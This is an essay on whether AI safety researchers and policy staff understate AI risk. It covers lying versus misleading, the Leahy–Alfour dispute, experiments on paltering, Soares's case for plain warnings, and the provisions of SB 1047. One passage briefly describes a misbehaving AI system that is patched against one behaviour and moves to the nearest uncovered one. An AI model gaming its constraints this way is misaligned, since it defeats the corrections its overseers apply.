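# Understatement of AI risk by safety researchers and policy staff

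## What the charge of understatement means

Much of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, grew out of the worry that companies will build systems more capable than people, and that people will then lose control of them and perhaps die out. Some who hold this worry are insiders, meaning that their work on AI safety depends on access. They write policy, make grants or advise people in power, as staff of governments, legislatures, think tanks, funders and AI companies. Since 2023 a number of critics, most of whom share the worry, have accused insiders of understatement, which means presenting a lower risk or a milder policy goal than they believe in. The alleged motive is to keep their access. For example, an insider may talk to a legislator about testing standards because a legislator who hears that AI may well kill everyone, and that work on the most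 capable models should stop, may not invite the insider back.

The more familiar complaint is the opposite one, that safety advocates exaggerate. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, objects to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and superintelligence as inevitable, because this pushes democratic governance, environmental limits and corporate accountability down the agenda. This complaint is about emphasis and can hold even if everyone is sincere. A harsher version accuses advocates of seeking money or attention by exaggerating a danger they privately think is small, which is the opposite of understatement.

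Both accusations compare what a person says with what that person believes. An official who thinks the risk is 1% and says so is not understating it, even if the estimate is badly wrong. The charge is hard to prove because it depends on what someone believes, and critics often rely on private conversations that outsiders cannot check.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Much of the quarrel is over the word "lie". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition, in which a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Under this definition, nobody can lie by saying nothing or by saying something they believe to be true, even if they mean to deceive.

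People can deceive others a great deal within those limits. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Misleading someone means causing a false belief through true statements, emphasis or omission, so Mary has misled John without lying. Reticence is milder still, because a reticent person doesn't volunteer a belief but doesn't try to create a false one either.

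The encyclopedia also records broader definitions, on which withholding information with intent to deceive is lying. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), the post that set off much of this dispute, applies the word to hiding a belief in ways that predictably mislead. Huppert and Levine, whose research Chicago Booth describes, use "dishonesty" as a broad term for lying, misleading and dodging questions. The narrow sense of "lie" distinguishes cases better, because people blame false statements, slanted statements and silence to different degrees, and using one word for all three prejudges the moral question.

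An omission starts to mislead when the listener has good reason to think the speaker would have mentioned the thing if it were true. Daniel Filan, commenting on Leahy and Alfour, pointed out that if he never mentions taking a weekly iron supplement, people will predictably assume he doesn't take one, yet no sensible person would call him a liar. His silence isn't misleading because nobody expects him to mention it.

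### Five forms of understatement

People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The plainest way to understate the risk is to give a lower p(doom) than one believes. A speaker can do this without saying anything false, because the term is so loose. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that it can mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200, or the chance that we die shortly after someone builds AGI, or after someone builds superintelligence. A person who believes the risk is 25% over the century and 2% over the next five years can truthfully answer "2%". A p(doom) given without a definition is therefore little evidence of whether the speaker is being candid.

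One form of understatement is softer vocabulary. "Tail risk" is a statistical term for the improbable ends of a distribution, so using it suggests to the listener that the event is unlikely. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) lists a sentence about companies managing "tail risks" among the things people say when they actually believe the danger is substantial. "Long-term" can mislead in a similar way, because the speaker may mean that the consequences would last a long time while the listener thinks the event is several decades away.

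In **substitution**, a speaker argues from a more acceptable concern than the one that moves them. The usual example is citing AI-aided bioweapons when the speaker's main worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests in ways that people can no longer stop. Eli Tyre, who had talked to a number of policy people while helping to evaluate grants, described the pattern in a reply to Leahy and Alfour. He guessed that most people who argue from bioweapons do believe in that danger but worry more about an AI takeover. He didn't call this a lie, since nobody had made up the danger, and he warned that he was far from the centre of policy work.

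**A hidden policy preference.** The Overton window is the range of policies that people can propose at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. In 2023 the proposal at its edge was a pause, meaning a halt to frontier AI development. A pause can be temporary, conditional on a safety test, or indefinite, and it can bind one country or the whole world. The responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI company's published rules tying further development to safety measures at set levels of capability, was comfortably inside the window. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, promoted RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

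Arguing for an RSP while believing that a pause would be better is second-best advocacy. One reader of Leahy and Alfour defended the practice by comparing it to a minimum wage campaign. The reader argued that someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and that this is dishonest only if they misrepresent their preference for $20 elsewhere. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought that organisations should state both their ideal policy and the one they are currently pushing for, which would remove most of the problem.

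It is also easy to misjudge what an insider's first choice is. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered some rough guesses, which he called not well considered, of the chance of doom under different policies adopted in 2024:

| Policy | Greenblatt's guess at p(doom) |
|---|---|
| None specified | 35% |
| US executive order pausing the scaling-up of models | 25% |
| A good regulator, backed by law, requiring something like RSPs | 5% |
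| Global halt to all AI-related progress for ten years or more, starting with hardware | 3% |

Greenblatt noted that the figures partly reflect what else would probably be going well in a world able to adopt each policy. Even so, a person with these beliefs who lobbies for a regulator rather than a simple scaling pause is asking for the policy they think works better. They are settling for less only in comparison with the global halt.

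**Hidden affiliations** fit the definition of understatement least well, because the message itself may be accurate. But a listener who doesn't know who employs or funds the speakers, or which circle they belong to, cannot tell whether several moderate speakers formed their opinions independently. Critics of insiders have faced the same complaint. In October 2023 the website of Control AI, a campaign against RSPs, named nobody. Eric Neyman asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection with the campaign. Neyman worked at the research group of Paul Christiano, whom the pair had criticised. The site later named the campaign's director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture. Filan thought the demand for names went too far, since people can have good reasons to speak anonymously, such as avoiding unfair retaliation.

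### The adviser and the senator

Suppose an adviser on AI policy thinks there is a 25% chance of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad by mid-century. She would favour an indefinite global halt to frontier AI development. A senator asks her how worried he should be about AI. She could give any of these answers.

| Answer | What she says | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Full candour | "Very. I'd say one in four that it ends in extinction or something about as bad. If I could stop frontier development worldwide, I would. Many good people would give you a lower number." | Candid |
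| Open refusal | "I'd rather not give you my personal odds. I can tell you what the testing bill would do." | Reticent |
| Bioweapons | "It worries me that a terrorist could use one of these models to make a biological weapon." | Misleading |
| Tail risk | "Some serious people see a long-term tail risk. It deserves study." | Misleading |
| Flat denial | "Not very. I'd put it under one percent." | Lying |

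Her refusal is reticence because the senator knows she has a number that she hasn't told him. If she had gone straight to the testing bill without saying anything about her own view, he might have inferred from the modest bill that the danger was modest too, and her silence would have begun to mislead him.

Whether an answer understates the risk depends as much on the question as on the wording. Every word of the bioweapons answer is true, but a senator who asks a specialist how worried to be expects to hear her biggest worry, and he will assume that bioweapons are it. If she said that bioweapons worried her *most*, she would be lying. If he had asked what the biosecurity clause in the bill was for, her original answer would have been candid.

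The tail-risk answer is literally true because it attributes the view to other people, and some serious people do hold it, though she doesn't. If she called it a tail risk as her own view, she would be saying something she doesn't believe, since a one-in-four chance isn't a tail risk. Tyre proposed a stricter test, under which a person lies if, asked directly about AI takeover, they give an answer that implies a lower risk than they privately believe in. The tail-risk answer falls just short of a lie on the traditional definition, but it probably is one under Tyre's test.

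Someone can be candid about the danger and still hold back about the remedy. "One in four, and I support the testing bill" contains nothing false, but the senator may conclude that the speaker thinks the bill is enough to deal with a risk that large. Many of the real arguments about RSPs are about answers like this. It is also possible to be candid without being rude. Soares suggests telling a senator that he need not agree, giving an honest reading of the evidence, and offering to work together in the meantime where interests overlap.

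Real cases are harder to classify. At a Senate committee hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and how soon they might arrive. Jason Matheny, who then headed the think tank RAND, said he didn't know and that the question was very difficult. Readers of Leahy and Alfour disagreed about what to call this. Oliver Habryka thought it would count as a lie by Tyre's test, though he didn't much like the test. Tyre himself was on the fence. Ben Pace called it hiding. Arthur Conmy at first took the question to be about timing, which would make "I don't know" a fair reply, but later mostly accepted that Matheny had chosen not to discuss the risk. All of them were guessing at what Matheny privately believed, and his answer may have been true.

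### Why an insider might soften

Insiders have reasons to keep their access and their credibility, and the two are hard to separate. A commenter who posts as simeon_c recalled that just before the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, a very senior figure in AI policy had called the letter stupid, saying it would make later policy work much harder. Working near government also seems to change people's views on this. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, an online dialogue, a participant posting as OliviaJ said that they used to have a rant much like Leahy and Alfour's, but had grown more sympathetic to people working with government since moving to Washington. That change could come from learning how the place works or from getting used to its habits.

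Employment is a cruder pressure. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the 2023 post by one of its two authors, acknowledges that some people lie only while they work at a particular company, because candour might get them fired or cause trouble for colleagues. Funding creates opposing incentives. AlgorithmWatch reports that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Grantees have a reason not to embarrass so large a funder, but they also have a reason to sound worried, because the money is given out of concern about alignment.

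Honest doubt can also look like understatement. A 25% chance of catastrophe is a judgement, and an adviser who holds it may come down to 12% after considering why colleagues she respects say 5%. If she then tells the senator 12%, she is not understating her view. People can be even less sure about policy than about the number. Seth Herd, another commenter, said the position he hears from most serious safety people is that everyone should shut AI development down, but nobody can, and a failed attempt might raise the odds of extinction, so they don't know what to advocate in public. An outsider would hear much the same hesitation from such a person as from someone hiding a firm view.

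### From the pause letter to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The dispute then shifted from whether respectable people could mention extinction to what they should ask governments to do about it. Anthropic published its RSP in September, and Leahy and Alfour's post followed on 24 October.

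In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and report on them, but the governor vetoed it. Public talk of extinction faded for a while, then picked up in 2025, when Soares published his post arguing that understatement defeats its own purpose and later, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That year Buteau and Bagiński's *Safety researchers should take a public stance* focused on company staff who would privately prefer a ban on AGI to the present race.

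In February 2026, Alfour complained in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that policy organisations worry about respectability and the Overton window when most policymakers have never heard the case for concern about AI risk. Another dispute that year was over how Anthropic's leaders and staff describe the danger of what they are building.

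## The view that hiding a belief is a form of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour wrote their October 2023 post after discussing pauses and moratoriums with AI safety people, investors, business contacts and politicians. They complained that too many of these people reasoned in the same way. These people thought that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but was infeasible, so they would argue for something feasible, even if it wasn't ideal. They also thought that if they endorsed anything too extreme, others would take them less seriously on the feasible proposal, so they would be tactical in what they said while avoiding outright lies.

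Leahy and Alfour argue that anyone who is tactical in this way is lying. Their definition of lying includes "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", regardless of what the speaker intends or how it feels to them.

Their main example was the RSP. Many AI safety people, they wrote, endorsed RSPs much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that a saner world would stop all AGI progress immediately. The pair said this had damaged their campaign, because people kept telling them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community, particularly those close to Open Philanthropy, thought there was an acceptable way to keep scaling up models. They also objected that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the extreme end of an already extreme position.

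They called this "lying for personal gain", a phrase they apply to anyone who says things mainly to mislead people about what they believe, for influence or power. It covers safety people who do this to keep their ties with AI companies and seem reasonable to politicians. It also covers company leaders who admit in private that AGI progress should stop, but won't say so in public because that would handicap them against their competitors.

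Leahy and Alfour propose that people should publicly state their true beliefs about grave matters. They imagine Open Philanthropy and ARC, the nonprofit behind ARC Evals, issuing a press release stating that a sane world would stop AGI progress, and that if it doesn't stop, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Safety staff at the companies would repeat the message, then any company leaders who agreed with it, and all of them would coordinate openly against organisations that kept racing. Leahy and Alfour accept that people who speak out will suffer for it personally in the short term.

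### The argument, premise by premise

The post is a polemic, but it contains an argument that can be set out in steps:

1. Many insiders believe that a saner world would stop all AGI progress now.
2. They hide this belief, or voice milder ones more loudly, in ways that predictably give listeners a false idea of what they think.
3. Hiding a belief in ways that predictably cause false beliefs is lying.
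4. Lying in public about grave matters is wrong, unless the liar has a much stronger reason than gaining influence.
5. These insiders have no stronger reason.
6. So these insiders are doing wrong, and should say in public what they believe.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the claim that many insiders want a halt rests on conversations with people the pair don't name. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams held this view, and worried that the proposed norm would lead to accusations that "genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty". The phrase "in a saner world" is also vague. Someone can think that a united world would stop and still think that a halt by one country today would do little good or even some harm. Paul Christiano, whom the pair had accused of "the loudest silence", published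 a statement roughly along these lines the same day.

Leahy and Alfour's contacts had evidently concluded that most of the community was against a halt, which is some evidence that the insiders' conduct predictably misled people. The most upvoted reply on the forum, by a commenter called Daniel, disputed that this made the insiders dishonest. He compared them to an honest campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but asks for $15. In the same way, he argued, a person can think that a perfect society would pause, but that RSPs make more sense to advocate in the society we have.

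Daniel is right about the wage campaign, but the comparison works partly because everyone can guess that a campaigner for $15 would be happy with $20, since both demands are for higher pay. A listener can't infer "I would stop all of this if I could" from "I support RSPs" in the same way, because an RSP is a set of rules for continuing. Many people who support RSPs think that continuing is fine, and that is the conclusion Leahy and Alfour's contacts drew. A wage campaigner can probably stay honest without ever mentioning $20, but an insider who wants a halt probably has to say so at least once, where the audience is likely to see it.

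The premise about motive is weaker than the phrase "personal gain" suggests. An adviser who seeks influence with a senator so that a testing bill will pass needn't profit from it. Leahy and Alfour anticipate this defence and reply that a promise to do good things with one's influence isn't enough to justify a lie. That standard for how good a reason must be would apply equally to someone entirely unselfish, so the accusation of selfishness makes the argument more heated without supporting it.

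They raise the hardest question about their rule, which is whether you should be honest if you think honesty makes doom more likely. They say yes, because lies hurt potential allies at random, lies make lying more acceptable to the people around you, and staff copy the conduct of founders, funders and early employees. But these are all reasons to think that honesty makes doom *less* likely, so they don't justify honesty when it makes doom more likely.

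Alfour returned to exceptions in his follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, where he allows lying to a murderer who comes to the door asking where your friend is. An insider might claim that preventing extinction is the same case on a larger scale. Alfour answers that people who find a good reason why the rule doesn't apply to them are usually wrong, and that they should follow the rule first and examine their reasoning later. This seems like sensible advice for anyone whose career would benefit from the exception. The comparison is also poor because the murderer is the threat, while the insider hopes the senator will help prevent extinction.

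### Whether it is lying

The definition of lying is the weakest premise. An insider who hides a belief for tactical reasons either keeps quiet or says only things they believe, and the traditional definition counts neither as lying. The only exception in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is silence that a convention turns into a statement. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror committed perjury by not raising his hand in response to questions, because the court took his silence as a "no".

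Leahy and Alfour do have some company among scholars. The encyclopedia lists several writers with wider definitions:

- Paul Ekman counts withholding information as lying, if the person intends to deceive.
- Sissela Bok counts any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, which can include a true one.
- Jörg Meibauer counts a true statement that implies something the speaker believes to be false.

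All of these still require the speaker to have a particular intention. Leahy and Alfour's definition goes much further, because it applies "regardless of your intentions". The closest match in the encyclopedia is Smith's definition, which counts as lying any behaviour whose *function* is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information.

Alfour made the step explicit in his follow-up, where he defined a lie as "anti-information", which predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. On this definition, people can lie by accident. He gives the example of a colleague who missed five self-assigned deadlines in a row and promised each time that the next one was definite. Alfour admits that most people would call this bullshit, but he finds it practical to call it lying. He also thinks that someone can be as honest as they know how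 to be and still lie consistently, by sincerely repeating arguments that their group has refined for its own convenience.

Suppose an adviser lowers her estimate of AI risk from 25% to 12% after considering her colleagues' views, and tells a senator 12%. On Alfour's account, she has lied if her colleagues' arguments survived mainly because they were convenient. But the charge of understatement is that insiders say something different from what they believe, and she told the senator what she believes. Alfour's definition therefore doesn't distinguish understatement from a mistake.

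Readers of the follow-up found other problems. One asked who has to be able to predict the false belief. If it is the speaker, nobody can lie by accident. If it is the listener, they will discount what they hear and won't end up more wrong. If it is an imaginary person who knows all the facts, nobody can apply the test in practice. Another reader said that they hold a lot of information in confidence and that this affects their other beliefs. When the answer to a question depends partly on a secret, they may be unable to give a reply that is honest in Alfour's sense. People who work for governments and AI companies must run into this regularly.

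The word "deception" already describes most of what Leahy and Alfour object to. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* uses it to cover misleading truths and the deliberate withholding of information from someone who then draws a false conclusion. *a criteron for deception* defines deception in general as "misinformation on expectation", which is almost the same idea as anti-information. Daniel suggested that their post would have been substantially better with a word like "mislead". He thought the pair had picked a loaded term so that their opponents would have to start by defending themselves. Another commenter found this pedantic and complained that the most popular reply had avoided the substance.

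### The argument with "mislead" in place of "lie"

The argument is easier to judge if "lying" is replaced with "misleading". The third premise would then be that hiding a belief is misleading if you can foresee that it will cause a false belief and you let that happen. The fourth would be that misleading the public about grave matters is wrong without a very strong reason. The conclusion still follows, but it applies to fewer people. It no longer applies to insiders who don't want a halt, those who openly decline to give a view, or those who had no idea what their listeners would infer. It still applies to an insider who praises an RSP to a legislator, knowing the legislator will wrongly conclude that the insider considers further scaling acceptable. Leahy and Alfour were mostly angry about people like that, so the revised argument keeps most of what they wanted.

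But the moral premise then needs its own defence, since fewer people have a firm rule against misleading than against lying. Daniel thought it at least not obvious that omitting something is as bad as stating a falsehood, and was fairly sure that most people don't think so. Some philosophers agree that lying is special. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a lie is a breach of faith in a way that other deceptions are not, because the liar gets the victim to place faith in him. Jennifer Saul, on the other hand, has argued that misleading someone is not in general morally better than lying to them. Paul Faulkner takes a middle position, arguing that a speaker who implies something clearly enough has told it to the listener, and has lied if they believe it to be false.

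There is also a practical argument against relying on a bare rule against lying. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* compares such a rule to a patch on a misbehaving AI system, which penalises one bad behaviour and so pushes the system towards the nearest one the patch doesn't cover. Similarly, a person who mustn't say anything false is pushed towards misleading people with carefully selected truths. According to Leahy and Alfour, the people they confronted defended themselves by saying that "we don't state things we do not believe", a rule that still permits this.

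### How speakers and listeners judge a misleading truth

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports a series of experiments on whether people resent a misleading truth as much as a lie. It defines "paltering" as the active use of true statements to create a false impression.

In one experiment, 550 people online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or lie that the car had never had problems. The others could either tell the truth or palter, meaning mislead the buyer with a true statement, by saying that the car had started without trouble the week before at −5°F. The truth gave a 30% chance of a $1 bonus, the palter 60% and the lie 80%. Although lying gave the best chance of a bonus, only 55% of those who could lie did so, compared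 with 71% of those who could palter. On a seven-point scale of how ethical each was, people rated the palter 4.05 and the lie 2.12.

A survey of 184 executives on a Harvard negotiation course supported the same conclusion. Of these, 52% said that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, but only 21% said that they told outright lies that often. About a third thought of their palters as honest. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five co-authors, has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page on where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say that this survey was the only part of the paper for which she helped collect data, and the fourth doesn't know. The paper's experiments don't depend on the survey.

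So people who palter feel better about it than people who lie. The next experiment tested how paltering affects the person being misled. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land, negotiating face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the student asked about this, the buyer either admitted it, lied by denying it, or paltered by remarking that his firm had only ever developed residential property. The palter worked nearly as well as the lie. After the palter, 8% of students realised what the buyer was planning, compared with 3% after the lie and 92% after the truth. On average, the students would accept $46.5 million after the palter, $45.2 million after the lie and $53.6 million after the truth.

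The researchers then revealed the buyer's real plan and asked the students what they thought of him. They also put a similar scenario to 155 people online, who only had to imagine the sale. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, after people had learned the truth:

| Rating | Honest answer | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's honesty (80 students, face to face) | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |
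| Trust in the buyer (155 people, online) | 3.54 | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Willingness to negotiate with him again (same 155) | 4.22 | 3.44 | 3.45 |

Rogers and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the palter and the lie in any of these rows, and concluded that people judge the two about equally severely. The samples are too small to rule out a modest difference, and the palterer scored slightly higher on honesty and trust. But the penalty for misleading people at all is much larger than any added penalty for using a false statement to do it.

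People who mislead in this way tend to think they were more honest than the people they misled do. In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated over the land by online chat, and the researchers told some buyers to palter and others to answer truthfully. The buyers told to palter later rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Part of this gap comes from sellers losing out in the deal, since the buyers told to be honest rated themselves at 6.1 and their sellers rated them at 4.6. (A fifth of those buyers paltered anyway, which probably lowered their sellers' ratings.) The extra gap for the palterers was only marginally significant, but the result fits a simpler study in which 258 people imagined themselves on one side or the other of the car sale. Those in the seller's place rated the seller's ethics at 3.42, and those in the buyer's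 place rated them at 2.49.

In the last experiment, people also found their own paltering harder to excuse when it answered a direct question. The 255 participants imagined having paltered about the engine of a car they were selling. They rated their own ethics at 2.74 when the buyer had asked about the engine, and at 3.41 when he had only said he assumed it had problems. Everyone in the study played the deceiver, although the paper's abstract describes this as a finding about how the targets of deception see it.

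### The senator's five answers

When a senator asked the adviser with a 25% estimate how worried to be about AI, she had five possible answers. Her bioweapons answer closely resembles the remark about residential property. It may already be a lie on Meibauer's or Faulkner's definition, because she implies fairly clearly that bioweapons are her main worry. If the experiments are any guide, she will think of the answer as more or less honest, and the senator will rate it close to a lie if he ever learns her real view. Her remark that some serious people see a "long-term tail risk" would probably be judged about the same way. Both would be answers to a direct question, and even palterers find it hard to excuse paltering in that case.

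The flat denial, "under one percent", wouldn't gain her much. In the land experiment, the lie fooled only slightly more people than the palter did, and the buyer got about the same price with either.

The students who heard the truth held out for about $7 million more than those who heard the palter, so the buyer lost money by being honest. Insiders therefore have reason to fear that speaking plainly will hurt them, at least in the short run.

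We can learn little about open refusal from these experiments. Saying "I'd rather not give you my personal odds" probably isn't a lie even on Alfour's definition, since a senator who hears it is likely to guess, correctly, that the number is alarming. But it breaks Leahy and Alfour's proposed rule that people should state their beliefs about grave matters. That rule therefore requires more than not lying, even in their very broad sense of the word.

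The buyers in these studies misled strangers to take their money, whereas the adviser may mislead the senator because she thinks it will help to protect him. He might forgive her more easily, or he might be angrier because he was relying on her for advice, which nobody expects from the other side in a negotiation. The experiments can't show which reaction is more likely.

They do suggest that the senator could learn more by asking directly. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, by Schweitzer and Croson, of the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask a direct question never learned about the fault. Sellers who were asked one were far more likely to admit it, although some lied. If the senator asked "What worries you most about AI?", the adviser would find it much harder to rely on the bioweapons answer and would have to tell him her main worry, refuse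 to answer, or lie.

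## The view that understatement defeats its own purpose

Leahy and Alfour have no good answer to an insider who thinks honesty would make catastrophe more likely. Nate Soares answers that this insider has probably misjudged the audience. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In his mid-2025 post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he appeals much more to effectiveness than to duty. He writes that people regularly tell him he is an idealist in love with truth who is trying to dodge a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. He thinks the trade-off is mostly imaginary, because softened warnings work badly.

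If plain warnings turned out to put legislators off, Soares would lose most of his reason for giving them, while someone who thinks it wrong to mislead the public would still have a reason to give them. He also had a book to sell, which the post asks readers to pre-order, though he says he had been making the same case for a few years.

### What he means by courage

By courage Soares means the content of what someone says. A polite speaker can have it, and a loud one can lack it. When commenters found the idea slippery, he gave examples, most of them paired with what the speaker privately believes:

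| What the speaker believes | What the speaker says | Soares's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The race to superintelligence is reckless | Humanity shouldn't be doing this | Courageous |
| AI will probably kill the listener | "This is your most likely cause of death" | Courageous |
| All AI companies should shut down, including the speaker's own | Exactly that | Courageous, though staying at the company may not be |
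| The danger from superintelligence is pressing | We can all agree that terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons from AI | Cowardly |
| The danger is substantial | Even a very small chance deserves attention, because the stakes are so high | Cowardly |

Soares's test is whether the speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue" and said how dire they think it is. He isn't asking people to cause as much alarm as they can. He adds that someone who puts the chance of disaster fairly low only because they expect humanity to change course should still say that the present course leads to disaster.

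This test is stricter than a ban on misleading people. The adviser's bioweapons and "tail risk" answers to the senator both fail it. Her open refusal to give her odds also fails, because the senator still hasn't heard what the problem is.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought his acquaintances who worked on the California bill SB 1047 would happily say that AI companies ridiculously lack the constraints that might help mitigate extreme risks from their work. Soares found even this a bit cowardly. He replied that if a car is hurtling towards a cliff, you shout "stop" and don't suggest a talk about "gravity risks". He also thought that the phrase "help mitigate extreme risks" lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny one day and large the next. He has a point about that phrase, but his objection to the word "risk" seems too fussy, since his own first example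 of courage calls the race "ridiculously risky".

### What he thinks the safer topics cost

In the same thread Soares broke his case into numbered claims. He starts from substitution, which he calls a grave mistake.

Soares mainly argues that the acceptable concerns are often no easier to hear. His evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries. They feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", and thought this could start within three years. Soares says the guests told him afterwards how surprised they were, and that they have since spoken more plainly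 at other meetings, with what seemed to him good effects.

The story shows that a group of people who talk to politicians badly misjudged one of them. It shows nothing about persuasion, because the official held the belief before anyone spoke. Shlegeris took it as evidence about which beliefs go over well, not about how to express them. Soares can't share the details of such dinners, and he acknowledges the suspicion that officials just tell their supporters what they want to hear. That suspicion doesn't fit this case well, since the guests had just been talking about Iran, but an official who knew the guest list could have guessed what they cared about.

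Another claim is that the safer topics use up attention, since a legislator who spends a meeting on bioweapons hasn't spent it on loss of control. This is true almost by definition if loss of control is the larger danger, but it does little to persuade an insider who believes the alternative to a meeting about bioweapons is no meeting.

Soares also thinks that substitution confuses people trying to make sense of the situation. If they hear that AI might kill everyone and then hear a request for annual reports, they have reason to doubt either the warning or the request.

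He also argues that mild proposals turn possible allies into enemies, because some people would agree about extinction but dislike ordinary regulation of technology companies. Elon Musk, who has long worried about AI and dislikes regulators, is an obvious test case. He supported SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, treats his endorsement as the most valuable one the bill received. Musk is only one case, but the mild bill did not turn him into an opponent.

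The last of these claims is that people notice evasion. In Soares's words, "People can often tell when you're being fishy." The experiments on misleading truths give him little support, since hardly any of the students selling land saw through the buyer's slanted remark. Soares could fairly reply that those students met the buyer only once, whereas a legislator can compare what an adviser says from one year to the next. He expects exasperation when the adviser finally says that everyone may die.

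### Discomfort mistaken for a forecast

Soares suspects that intelligent people soften their claims, despite how badly this works, because they confuse the thought that they would feel uncomfortable saying something far from the social consensus with the thought that it would go over poorly. The discomfort feels like knowledge about the audience, so they never collect evidence that could correct it.

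He also thinks that listeners pick up on shame, so a person who mentions extinction in an embarrassed way teaches them that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. He concludes that a nervous attempt that falls flat isn't a good test of whether plain speech works. That is reasonable, but it also lets him explain away almost any failure, since an observer can always say that the speaker seemed ashamed.

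He thinks a third cause is that AI safety people argue so much about whether the chance of doom is 25% or above 90% that they come to think of themselves as uncertain. When an official asks how bad things look, they convey that uncertainty and forget that both camps find the situation reckless. Shlegeris was sceptical that this happens much. Another commenter was cautious for a different reason. They said that at a 25% chance of doom they couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without specifying how, and they pointed to the Iranian revolution.

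Shlegeris also disliked the advice, in an earlier wording of the post, to share concerns as if they were obvious. He thought people relax when a speaker understands what they do and don't already believe, and that treating a contentious claim as obvious makes them wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. He said one of his own talks had gone wrong this way. Soares agreed that nobody should condescend or pretend, and the post now refers to remembering how "straightforward and sensible and widely supported" the key concerns are.

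### What SB 1047 required

Most of the argument about effectiveness came down to one bill. Soares described SB 1047 as more or less a requirement that AI companies file annual safety reports, and he is friends with some of the people who helped draft it. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), asked for a good deal more than that. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive modifications of such models. Their developers would have had to:

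- keep the ability to shut a model down promptly;
- write a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a redacted copy;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or acts by a model with little human supervision that would be serious crimes if a person had committed them. If a violation killed or injured someone, or put the public in imminent danger, a court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

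Soares's summary leaves out the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the fines, but it does capture how the bill would have felt to a careful company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who backed the bill, gave a similar but more sympathetic summary in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, where he described most of its demands as having a policy, telling the state what it is and following it.

Soares also says that the California Legislature quickly "defanged" the bill, and he is right about the central standard. Under an early draft, a developer could escape most of the duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The legislature changed that to "provide reasonable assurance", and the final bill asked only for reasonable care, which Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, calls the default standard in common law. But lawmakers also strengthened the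 bill by adding outside audits. An Assembly committee proposed that the audits begin in 2028, and the final bill moved them two years earlier.

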